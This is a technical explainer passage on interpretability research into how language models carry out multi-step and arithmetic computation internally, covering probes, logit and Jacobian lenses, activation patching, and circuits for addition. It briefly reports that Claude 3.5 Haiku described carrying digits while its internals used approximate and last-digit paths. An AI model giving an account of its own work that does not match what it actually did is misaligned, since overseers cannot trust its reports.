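Adding layers to the small transformer did not raise the ceiling, so the number of layers doesn't explain it. Language models that trained on paths of six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance, yet models that trained on five-step paths could then solve some of those longer ones. The models had the capacity for the longer computation but did not learn it from the longer problems alone. Training rewarded only a correct final answer, so a strategy that got four of six steps right received no reward.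 When Xu and colleagues let models write down the path, the models learned to solve twenty-step problems in 20 training updates.

### Why the results don't conflict

An 8-billion-parameter model can be at chance on two lookups, while Astra makes no mistakes on chains of up to ten. This contrast can't isolate the effect of size, because Astra has also had different training data and further training after the base stage, and it may have a looped architecture. The contrast still matters for studying implicit evaluation inside a small open model, because a model that can't do the task has no mechanism for it that researchers could find.

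The mix of problems in a model's training also affects how many steps it can carry out internally. Xu and colleagues point to earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly because their training mixed short paths with long ones, which let them gradually extend a simple strategy. Ordinary text probably provides a similar mix for arithmetic, with a great many sums like 4 + 17, fewer expressions with two operations and fewer still with five. Models' failure to discover deep path-finding when trained only on deep problems may therefore be weak evidence about arithmetic, where they see easy cases early and often.

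Problems that take people equally long can require very different abilities. A contest problem may take a student twenty minutes because the right idea is hard to find, even if the calculation that follows is short. In Sudoku and KenKen, the rules are simple and each deduction depends on earlier ones, so broad knowledge helps much less. This would explain why Astra answers 77% of the competition problems but only 15% of the KenKen puzzles. However, its largest gains over GPT-5.5 include tasks that need several steps in sequence, such as the chains of lookups, so its advantage doesn't come only from knowledge.

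GPT-5.4's seven steps are also not a limit for current models in general. Xu and colleagues did not test Astra, and following a chain of lookups forwards may be easier than choosing between branches.

### What a correct answer leaves open

Models may have recalled some of these correct answers, because the test problems, or close variants, may have been in the training data. This is especially likely for contest problems, which people post online with their solutions. If a model recalls the answer to a problem that takes a student twenty minutes, that answer still counts towards the horizon as twenty minutes of mathematics.

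A model is less likely to recall the answer to a problem with unfamiliar numbers, but it may still use a rule of thumb. For example, 137! ends in 33 zeros. A model may get this by counting the multiples of 5, 25 and 125 up to 137 (27 + 5 + 1), or by starting from the rule that the number of zeros is a little under a quarter of 137 and refining that estimate.

Xu and colleagues removed one shortcut by leaving out paths of two steps, which a model can solve by naming whatever node is linked to the target. Their task still allows more than one method. When there were three or more branches, the small transformer's attention concentrated on the path back from the target, as expected if the network traced that path. With only two branches, this pattern was missing even where the model succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that it followed one branch forwards and chose the other if the first missed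 the target.

When the language models failed on paths longer than those they had trained on, they mostly named a node on the correct path other than the first one. They had picked the right branch but stopped tracing too early, an error that a model guessing among the starting point's neighbours would not make.

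## How can researchers detect a value that the model never writes?

Answers and errors give only indirect evidence of how a model reached a result, so researchers also search its internal states for intermediate values. For (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, they would look for 21 in the residual stream at the position of 17 or later. If a simple procedure can recover 21 from a vector there, the value is present. The model may also have computed it, meaning that the network itself combined 4 and 17 into 21, and may use it, meaning that a change to the 21 would change the answer.

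### Linear probes

To build a linear probe for the value of the bracket, a researcher runs the model on thousands of similar expressions. Each time, the researcher saves the vector h from one layer and position, together with the correct value. The probe gives every candidate value v a score,

score(v) = w_v · h + b_v

where w_v is a list of weights as long as h, and b_v is a constant. Training adjusts these numbers until the correct value usually gets the highest score. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new prompts. For a digit with ten equally common values, guessing gives 10%.

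High accuracy shows that the value is present, but the probe may have done the last part of the calculation itself. Suppose one entry of h equals the first number in the bracket and another entry equals the second. A probe that outputs a quantity can give both entries a weight of 1 and ignore the rest. It will then output 21 for 4 and 17, even though the network never added them. A probe also can't show that the model uses the value, because it reads the vector without affecting the model's output.

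### Translating a vector into tokens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It takes the unembedding, which the model normally applies after its last layer, and applies it to an earlier vector:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before multiplying by W_U. The result ranks the whole vocabulary. If "21" ranks first after layer 50 of 80, the vector at that layer already resembles one from which the model would output 21.

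The method assumes that every layer represents a given token in the same direction, which is roughly true near the end of the network but less true in earlier layers. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic designed the Jacobian lens to correct for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes per small change in each input.

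Suppose vectors had only two entries, and the remaining layers turned (x, y) into (2y, x + y). The Jacobian would have the rows (0, 2) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the vector (3, 0) would give (0, 3). A vector along the first direction in the middle of the network would therefore end up along the second direction at the end, but the logit lens would decode it as if it stayed along the first.

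In a real network the slopes differ from prompt to prompt, so the lens uses their average:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The E stands for an average over a thousand prompts of ordinary text, over every position t, and over t itself and all later positions t′. The readout is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

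The slopes for a single prompt reflect both what a vector generally makes the model likely to say and effects specific to that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average the slopes across prompts to isolate the general part. Ten prompts were enough for the lens to outperform competing methods.

A lens that considers only the next token will tend to miss words that are likely to appear later. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. After "Michael Jordan", the word "basketball" is unlikely to come next but quite likely to come later.

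Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) interpret the average statistically in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. If the vectors at a layer followed a normal distribution, J_ℓ would be exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of the model's average final state from that point on. Real vectors follow a normal distribution only approximately, and no linear map can reproduce the curvature of the layers between that layer and the end. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger for layers further from the end.

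A "tuned lens" uses a linear map that researchers train to predict the model's output from each layer. This training makes it good at predicting the output but poor at exposing intermediate values. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". From 38% of the way through the network onwards, the tuned lens showed "red" instead of Mars.

All of these lenses provide evidence that a value is present. Researchers don't fit the logit lens or the Jacobian lens to the correct sums, so these lenses are much less likely than a probe to do the addition themselves. If 21 ranks first in a lens's output but appears in neither the question nor the answer, that is fairly good evidence that the network produced it. Testing whether the answer depends on 21 requires experiments that change the vector.

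### Changing the vector

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 and (5 + 17) * 2 + 7, whose answers are 49 and 51. The researcher saves the vector at "17" after layer 30 of the second run, puts it in the same place in the first run and lets the model continue. If the answer changes from 49 to 51, the model uses something in that vector that differs between the prompts. Patching the whole vector doesn't show what that is. It could be the sum, 22 instead of 21, or just a copy of the 5.

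Patching can also reveal that a value is present but unused. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Aur Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which the model completes without writing the country. When Merin replaced the vector at the city's name with one from a city in another country, the answer changed to the other capital in 82% to 84% of prompts, for patches after layers 4 to 12. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 on. But replacing the whole vector there had almost no effect until after layer 20, so a researcher using only the readout would have looked for the computation in the wrong place.

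A narrower intervention swaps one concept's direction for another's. The Jacobian lens has a direction for every token. With v_s for the direction of the concept to remove, v_t for its replacement, and V for the matrix with these two as columns, Gurnee and colleagues compute

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so the two numbers in c measure how much of each direction h contains. The function σ swaps them. If h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the new vector contains 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of h at right angles to both directions does not change.

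For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts with randomly chosen replacements, the answer changed to the one the replacement implies in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Such a change shows both that the model uses the value and what the value is.

Nanda considered another explanation for such results. A prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne might activate a general direction for French things, which together with a direction for capital cities gives Paris. Swapping France for China would then change the answer even if the model never worked out the country as a separate step. In that case, swapping the answer should work at the same depth as swapping the country. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate concept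 took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda accepts this as strong evidence against the alternative explanation, but in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, both swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

A failed swap is much harder to interpret. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts asking for facts about them. Only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and swaps of number words did poorly. The model may handle small whole numbers somewhere else, or its internal code for them may not match the lens's directions. So if swapping 21 for 22 failed to change an answer, the model could still have used 21.

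### How far can one trust the Jacobian lens?

Anthropic collected commentaries on the work from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Nanda. Nanda believes the paper's main finding, that models keep intermediate values in a kind of working memory, and considers the lens a useful but imperfect way to read that memory.

The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. The word "blackmail", for instance, shows up as the fragment "black". Nanda points out that a model whose tokenizer splits numbers into digits probably still has a direction for twenty-two, but the lens has no entry for it. If the lens doesn't show a value, it is therefore risky to infer that the model lacks it, especially in Qwen models. This limitation doesn't weaken a positive finding in a model that has a token for the whole number.

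Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this problem with the "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word without using it. They averaged the model's vectors at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for the other words and corrected for directions in which the vectors vary a lot anyway. This gives a single direction for the whole word, however many tokens it has. The template lens worked about as well for four-token words as for one-token words, while the ordinary lens did much worse on the four-token words. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate value.

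The lens can also miss a quantity that it has tokens for. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires some record of the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the prompt asked for the count, and swapping every count in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties then changed an answer of 46 to 65. The same swap didn't change where the model broke the lines, so the model can apparently use a number in a form that the lens doesn't pick up.

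The lens is also noisy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports that the lens is most informative in Claude Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. In earlier layers, the top tokens mostly make no sense. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the influence that J_ℓ averages, and that the others add noise. Using only the top 10% to 20% of positions made the lens noticeably better at finding intermediate concepts. Noise in the early layers mainly weakens claims about when a value first appears, since the value may have been there before the lens could show it. It matters less for the order in which several values appear within the readable range.

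Nanda also expects many false positives, some from the method and some from people reading too much into a list of words, and would use the lens mainly to suggest hypotheses. The risk of false positives is a good reason to distrust a single striking token that someone picked from thousands of readouts. It is a weaker objection when the researcher has said in advance which value should appear and at which position.

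Nanda argues that errors do more harm in interventions. A lens direction captures only part of a concept and also contains other things, so removing it leaves some of the concept behind and disturbs the model in other ways. Both a failed swap and general damage to the output are therefore ambiguous. However, random disturbance would rarely change "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant, so the objection doesn't explain the successful swaps.

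One tester could not reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, two old and very small models. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger one. Fitting it on more text didn't help. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ, the Jacobian lens seemed to do better at 7 layers, but only because it then ranked commas and other common tokens highly on every prompt.

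This test mainly measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would produce next. Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens is the worst of their three lenses at this in Claude too. They don't regard this as a defect, because a lens that predicts the output tends to hide the intermediate steps.

The Jacobian lens also did worse on GPT-2 at predicting the following five tokens. This result is harder to dismiss, because the lens is supposed to show what a model is disposed to say later. The failure casts doubt on whether the lens gives a better translation in every model and at every layer, but it provides little evidence about unwritten intermediate values, because the test didn't measure them.

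### A copied digit that probes miss

Probes have a more basic problem than the lenses. Researchers often probe the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins, and conclude that the model computed a value if the probe succeeds and didn't if it fails. Merin tested this inference with the simplest possible value, a digit that appears in the question. If the model has the digit at that position and a probe can't read it, then a probe's failure to read a computed value is weak evidence that the model didn't compute it.

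Merin took school word problems and made ten copies of each, which differed only in the last digit of one number, for example from 30 to 39. The copies otherwise matched token for token, so any difference between the ten vectors at the last token must come from that digit. Merin subtracted the average of the ten vectors from each of them, which removes what the copies have in common, such as the story and the other numbers. A "minimal-pair probe" is trained on other problems and takes these remainders as input, while the standard probe takes the original vectors.

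| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best single-prompt probe with many more questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 92–97% | 15–23% | 36% (5,249 questions) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 79% on average | 14–17% | 31% (45,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88% on average | 12–14% | 19% (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% on average | 13–27% | 52% (45,249 questions) |

The digit is clearly present at the last token in all four models, but a standard probe does little better than guessing. Even the 52% applies only to the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and no other layer of that model got above 29%. Changing the digit affects the vector much less than changing the story does, and the two effects are partly along the same directions. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among ten copies was 5% to 7% of the spread between questions.

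The minimal-pair probe needs several versions of the same question, so it can't replace the standard probe. It can show that a digit is present, but it can't decode a single new prompt. Standard probes do work on some prompts. On bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where only the numbers vary, a standard probe read the last digits of both numbers with at least 96% accuracy. More training data of the right kind might also help standard probes with word problems.

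Successful probes are just as ambiguous. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a nearby park and varied either a number or a colour in it. In Ouro-1.4B, minimal-pair probes identified the number with 96% to 100% accuracy and the colour with 99% to 100%. Apparently most information in the prompt leaves some trace at the last token, even if the problem doesn't need it. A probe that seems to find a computed value there may be computing that value itself from the inputs.

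### Telling a sum from its ingredients

Merin therefore designed a series of tests for computed values. For example, a word problem might say that someone has 67 stickers, gets 12 more and then uses 24, so the answer is a + b − c = 67 + 12 − 24 = 55. In a twin problem, someone takes away 12 stickers instead of adding them, so the answer is a − b − c = 31. If the model works through the problems step by step, its state should at some point contain a + b = 79 in the first and a − b = 55 in the twin.

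Merin works with last digits and their remainders on division by 5. Here the last digits of a and b are 7 and 2. Their sum is 9, which leaves remainder 4, and their difference is 5, which leaves remainder 0. Remainders on division by 10 would be less suitable because the sum and the difference are always both odd or both even, so finding one remainder with a probe would also give partial information about the other.

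To show that the network has combined a and b, a probe must read their sum more accurately than it could from copies of the two digits. If a vector contains only separate codes for the digits, any linear score is a number that depends on a plus a number that depends on b. Such scores can't express most combinations of the two. For example, if a and b can each be only 0 or 1, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no linear probe can rank both pairs with an even sum above both pairs with an odd one. To measure how well copies alone would do, Merin trains the same probe on the bare digits. That probe's accuracy is the "copy ceiling", and any accuracy above it shows that the network has combined the operands in some way.

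But it might have combined them without adding. A generic mixture of a and b makes many functions of the two readable, including both a + b and a − b. The state should therefore follow the operation, with a + b standing out in the original problems and a − b in the twins. After removing what the copies explain, Merin measures how much of the remaining variation between states each value accounts for:

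D₊ = share of (a + b) − share of (a − b), in plus problems

D₋ = share of (a − b) − share of (a + b), in minus problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If the model favoured differences in all problems, D₋ would rise and D₊ would fall by the same amount, leaving I at zero. Merin then divides I by N, the average share of the value that the problem needs.

Mixing can produce a positive I by chance, so Merin created 420 sets of artificial states that contained copies and generic mixtures of the digits but not their sum or difference. The largest I/N among these sets was 0.19, and Merin set the threshold at 0.30.

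The last test checks whether the model uses the value of a + b. Merin "clamps" the vector, replacing only the part that lies along the directions for a + b with the corresponding part from another problem, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. The rate of such changes must be at least 10 percentage points higher than for the same operation on random directions.

The clamp must also leave out the directions of the copied digits. When Merin re-tested an earlier claim about chains of thought, a clamp that included these directions changed the value that the model wrote in 30% of pairs, compared with 2% for a clamp that left them out.

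### Testing the tests

Strict tests could reject everything, so Merin tried them on cases where the correct result was known. One control used problems in which Qwen2.5-7B writes an intermediate value b and then the answer. The model must have the value of b immediately before writing it.

The first version of the operation test failed this control. It compared how accurately probes read a sum and a difference, whereas the final version compares shares of variation. Just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote b, probes could read even random functions of the two operands with 99% to 100% accuracy, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the value the model needed.

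Merin replaced the test with the one based on shares, fixed its threshold and tried it on new controls. The new test detected the value in Qwen2.5-7B (I/N = 0.65) and Mistral-7B (I/N = 0.48), and gave no false positives on 420 new sets of artificial states. Merin substituted Mistral for a smaller Qwen model after seeing that the smaller model got only 78% of its problems right, below the required 80%, but did not change the test.

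The clamp also passed, changing the written value to the other problem's value in 61% of pairs when applied just before the model wrote b. This test is rather easy because b is the next token. The problems about cities and capitals are a harder test because the model never writes the country. In those problems, the clamp changed the answer in 79% of pairs when applied at the city's name and in none when applied at the last token of the prompt. These results agree with those from replacing the whole vector.

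Merin also trained five small transformers on problems with an unwritten value that the model needs eight tokens later. The clamp detected the value in all five, and only where the model used it. The operation test gave a positive result at every position where the value was readable, including positions where nothing used it. It also gave a positive result on one of 270 sets of artificial states. Merin therefore treats a positive operation test as a sign that the value is present, and relies on the clamp to test whether the model uses it. An unclear result doesn't show that the value is absent, since the test was already unclear three tokens before Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B wrote the correct value.

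### The unwritten sum in Ouro-1.4B

Ouro-1.4B is a looped transformer that runs its layers up to four times for each token. Merin gave it thousands of problems like the one about stickers. It answered 67% of the plus problems and 77% of the minus problems correctly without writing any steps. Merin examined the position of the answer's first digit, from which the model predicts the second.

In plus problems, a + b accounted for 0.006 of the remaining variation and a − b for 0.004. In minus problems, the shares were 0.001 and 0.008. D₊ is therefore 0.002, D₋ is 0.007, and I/N is 0.63, well above the threshold. The first digit of the answer also reflects whether the calculation involved a carry or a borrow, which depends on the operation. Removing this effect lowered I/N only to 0.57. So the state follows the operation, but the signal is tiny. The shares here are all below 1%, compared with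 11% to 15% where a model is about to write a value.

Even a stronger signal would not prove that Ouro adds a and b first. The sum a + b equals the answer plus c, so 79 is both 67 + 12 and 55 + 24. If the model reached 55 in some other way and its state also contained a copy of 24, any probe would give the same result. Researchers could try to separate the two possibilities by looking for the sum before the model has read c. The operation test gave an unclear result at the end of the sentence that gives b, although it would probably have detected a sum as strong as the later one. To produce the answer, the model takes b from the number's own token, not from the end of the sentence, so a running total might have formed somewhere else.

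The tests for use are also inconclusive. Clamping the directions for the answer during the first three loops changed the digit that Ouro wrote in 91% of pairs. Clamping the directions for a + b changed it in about 4%, compared with 0.3% for random directions. Merin's original rule also required a larger effect for a + b than for a − b. Ouro did not meet this requirement, so by that rule it does not use the sum. But later tests on the small transformers showed that this comparison often misses a value that a model does use. If the comparison is only with random directions, the effect of a + b is above chance but below the 10-point gain that Merin requires, so it is unclear whether Ouro uses the sum at that position.

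## How does a model add or multiply two numbers internally?

A model's internal arithmetic is easiest to trace when a problem has only two numbers and a short answer. Researchers have mostly studied such problems in GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and in the Llama 3 family. These models have one token for each small number, so they produce the whole answer in a single forward pass. Several groups have traced the calculation to individual neurons, and none found the column addition taught in schools. Their descriptions seem incompatible. Some say the model represents numbers as angles on a dial and adds the angles, while others say it uses a large collection of rough rules.

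### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. To see how GPT-J represents a number, the researchers ran it on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in the residual stream after the first layer. They found strong patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They also included a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. For numbers below 100, one direction in the stream also grew steadily with the number. Together this gives

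helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The matrix C, which the researchers fit to the model's vectors, turns these nine values into a full-length vector. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle. On the circle with period 10, each increase of 1 is a 36-degree step and 10 lands in the same place as 0, so the position gives the last digit. A point that moves around a circle while also moving steadily in a straight line traces a helix, which gives the representation its name.

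To add two numbers on a dial, one adds their angles. This is the "Clock" algorithm, which other researchers had earlier found in tiny transformers trained on remainders. For 36 + 59 it goes as follows:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, same as 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, same as 180° | ends in 5 |
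| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The straight-line part can separate 95 from 195. The dial with period 100 would then be enough to identify the number if the network could read it exactly, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the dial with period 10 and on opposite sides of the dial with period 2, so these two dials distinguish nearby numbers that are hard to tell apart on the dial with period 100.

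A formula with nine terms might fit the numbers' vectors even if the models don't use it, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether they do. They gave GPT-J a prompt with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with one for the right number. The real vector raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, and the helix fit alone raised it by 7.21. A generic nine-dimensional summary of the vectors raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

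In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a few attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) bring the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn that into scores for the answer tokens. What happens inside layers 14 to 18 is less clear. Adding angles with cosines and sines requires products, as in

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

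Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network uses such an identity, but they couldn't isolate the step. Their evidence for a helix of the sum is also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, or to divide by 5 and round down, the helix did worse than the generic summary, so the vectors for numbers probably contain more than the helix.

### Rough rules that add up to one answer

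Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, but started from the neurons. A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of a feed-forward block. It is large when the incoming vector matches a certain pattern, and the block then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. In the upper half of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Each of the four basic operations has its own set of important neurons, roughly 45% of which serve only that operation.

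For each important neuron, the researchers plotted how active it was for every pair of numbers. A single neuron in layer 24, for example, implements the rule that favours results between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to the remainder when a number is divided by some value, to a pattern of digits or to two equal operands. An automatic test assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one of these types.

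For 226 − 68, suppose only three such rules apply and each adds one point to every number it favours. The rule for the range from 150 to 180 is real, and the other two are invented for the example.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 140 to 165 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No other number gets three points, so the answer is 158. The real network has far more rules, and they overlap a good deal. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy on the prompts that type applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. When they instead switched off 25 neurons per layer in Pythia-6.9B, chosen from all the types that applied to the prompt, accuracy fell almost to zero.

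The model seems to get problems wrong because its rules add too little to the right answer's score, not because too few rules apply. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more neurons applied to the problems that the model got wrong, but in total they raised the right answer's score slightly less. Either some neurons failed to respond when they should have, or they favoured the right token too weakly. This explanation is tentative because the difference was small.

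The same neurons also help solve problems in other formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared bare sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The most important neurons for the three formats overlapped most when the researchers counted the top 50 to 100 in each layer. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activity comes from late layers and may simply carry the finished answer, so the result is better evidence of where the models produce the answer than of why they failed.

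### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units for tracing a calculation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for a model's feed-forward blocks. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, has up to 30 million "features". Only a few hundred are active on a typical token, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers can then graph which features drive which others for a single prompt.

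In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", the work divides into paths that run side by side. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The last-digit path goes from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". Neither gives the answer alone, but 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. (A third path, of middling precision, helps to narrow the range.)

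Both paths go from the inputs to the sum through what the researchers call lookup-table features, which respond to particular combinations, such as a 6 with a 9. The network needs an intermediate step of this kind because a feature, like a linear probe, can only add up separate contributions from the two numbers. A feature that was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which have different sums. On the last-digit path, the intermediate step amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums, much like the one people learn.

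Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph by reversing the activity of chosen features in the real model. When they reversed "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed, the approximate path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98, as expected if it had combined the 9 with another 9. The same reasoning predicts 92 when "ends in 9" is reversed, but Haiku answered 91. These results strongly support two separate paths but give weaker support to the detailed account of single digits. This is also one well-chosen example, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

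The model also uses the feature for "6 plus 9" in text where no addition is written out. In one text, the feature was active where the model had to predict the year of a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998, which a stored fact about the string "36+59" could not explain.

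Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had arrived at 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the graph for its answer in that conversation had the same approximate and last-digit features as before. The researchers point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do sums through whatever adjustments improve its predictions, so its explanation need not match its method. Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the case differs from a chain of thought, whose faithfulness is a separate question.

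### Six months after August

Researchers have found the dials and the rules in some of the same models, so they can hardly be two unrelated ways of adding. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire, a company that researches the internals of AI models, does the most to connect them. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". When the step was no longer than one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours.

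To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 into February. It does this even though language models represent the months on a circle, which would allow it to count six places round from August. Researchers showed this by patching the part of the residual stream that holds the result. When they copied it from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Such patches worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without patching. Patches in the other direction made the model complete a plain sum with 14 and never with a month.

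Sometimes the reverse patch produced 114 instead of 14, and the success rate of just over 60% counts both as successes. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't compute the hundreds digit when it adds months, since such sums are always small. This mistake is consistent with the dials, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every dial with a period of 2, 5, 10 or 100. The patches also revealed sums that the model had computed correctly and then failed to use. The model often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, but 63% of the patches from such failures contained the right sum, which is 30 in this example.

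Most of this addition happens in 28 neurons in the feed-forward block of layer 18, about 0.2% of the block. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds an arrow to its group's dial, with a fixed direction and a length set by the neuron's activity. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows in the period-10 group add up to one that points at 2, the last digit of 22. Two of the neurons affect whether the answer is odd or even, and without them the model's probability spreads to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

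On this view, the accounts mostly describe one mechanism at different levels. A neuron that is active for sums ending in 4 follows a rough rule, as in the bag-of-heuristics account, but it is also one of the arrows that together set the dial with period 10. A rule for a range of results plays a similar role to a position on the largest dial, and Haiku's two paths correspond to the large and small dials. Ameisen and colleagues likewise regard their features as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock method.

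They also found features that waves describe badly, such as those for sums that start with a 9. Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic patterns are only part of the mechanism, and their account has been tested more thoroughly for subtraction, multiplication and division. Researchers still disagree about how much of the computation relies on something other than periodic patterns. The disagreement is smaller than the labels "an algorithm" and "a bag of tricks" suggest, because adding angles is a general method that a network can carry out with neurons that each do something crude.

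The Goodfire study may also help explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Llama's feed-forward blocks multiply two projections of the incoming vector, and the trigonometric identity requires products of this kind. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting point from one projection and the step from the other. In plain sums, however, all 28 mix the two numbers in both projections, so the evidence that Llama multiplies cosines remains indirect.

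The researchers changed the model's answers by turning the dials, but only after enlarging the dial positions to about ten times their natural size. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls the account incomplete. Feucht and colleagues also don't know how the model converts 14 into February, or whether other models have a similar module. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that further training Llama 3.1 8B on the month questions sharpened the dials that already existed in layer 18. This suggests that the model improves by building on this machinery, at least in this case.

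### The order of events in longer sums

With longer numbers, a model must also handle carries. To study this, Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, chose Llama 3 8B Instruct because it got 97% of sums with one to six digits right, a higher share than any of three other open models. Yan trained linear probes on each of the model's 32 layers, at the last token of the prompt, and recorded the layer at which each kind of information became readable.

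Probes could identify the form of the expression (for example, whether the two numbers were equal) almost perfectly by layer 14. Carries became easier to read from layer 14 on and were almost perfectly readable by layer 19. The sum became readable over nearly the same layers, with a sharp rise around layer 16. The separate digits of the sum became reliably readable only in the last few layers, after about layer 28. With the logit lens, the correct answer first ranked at the top between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

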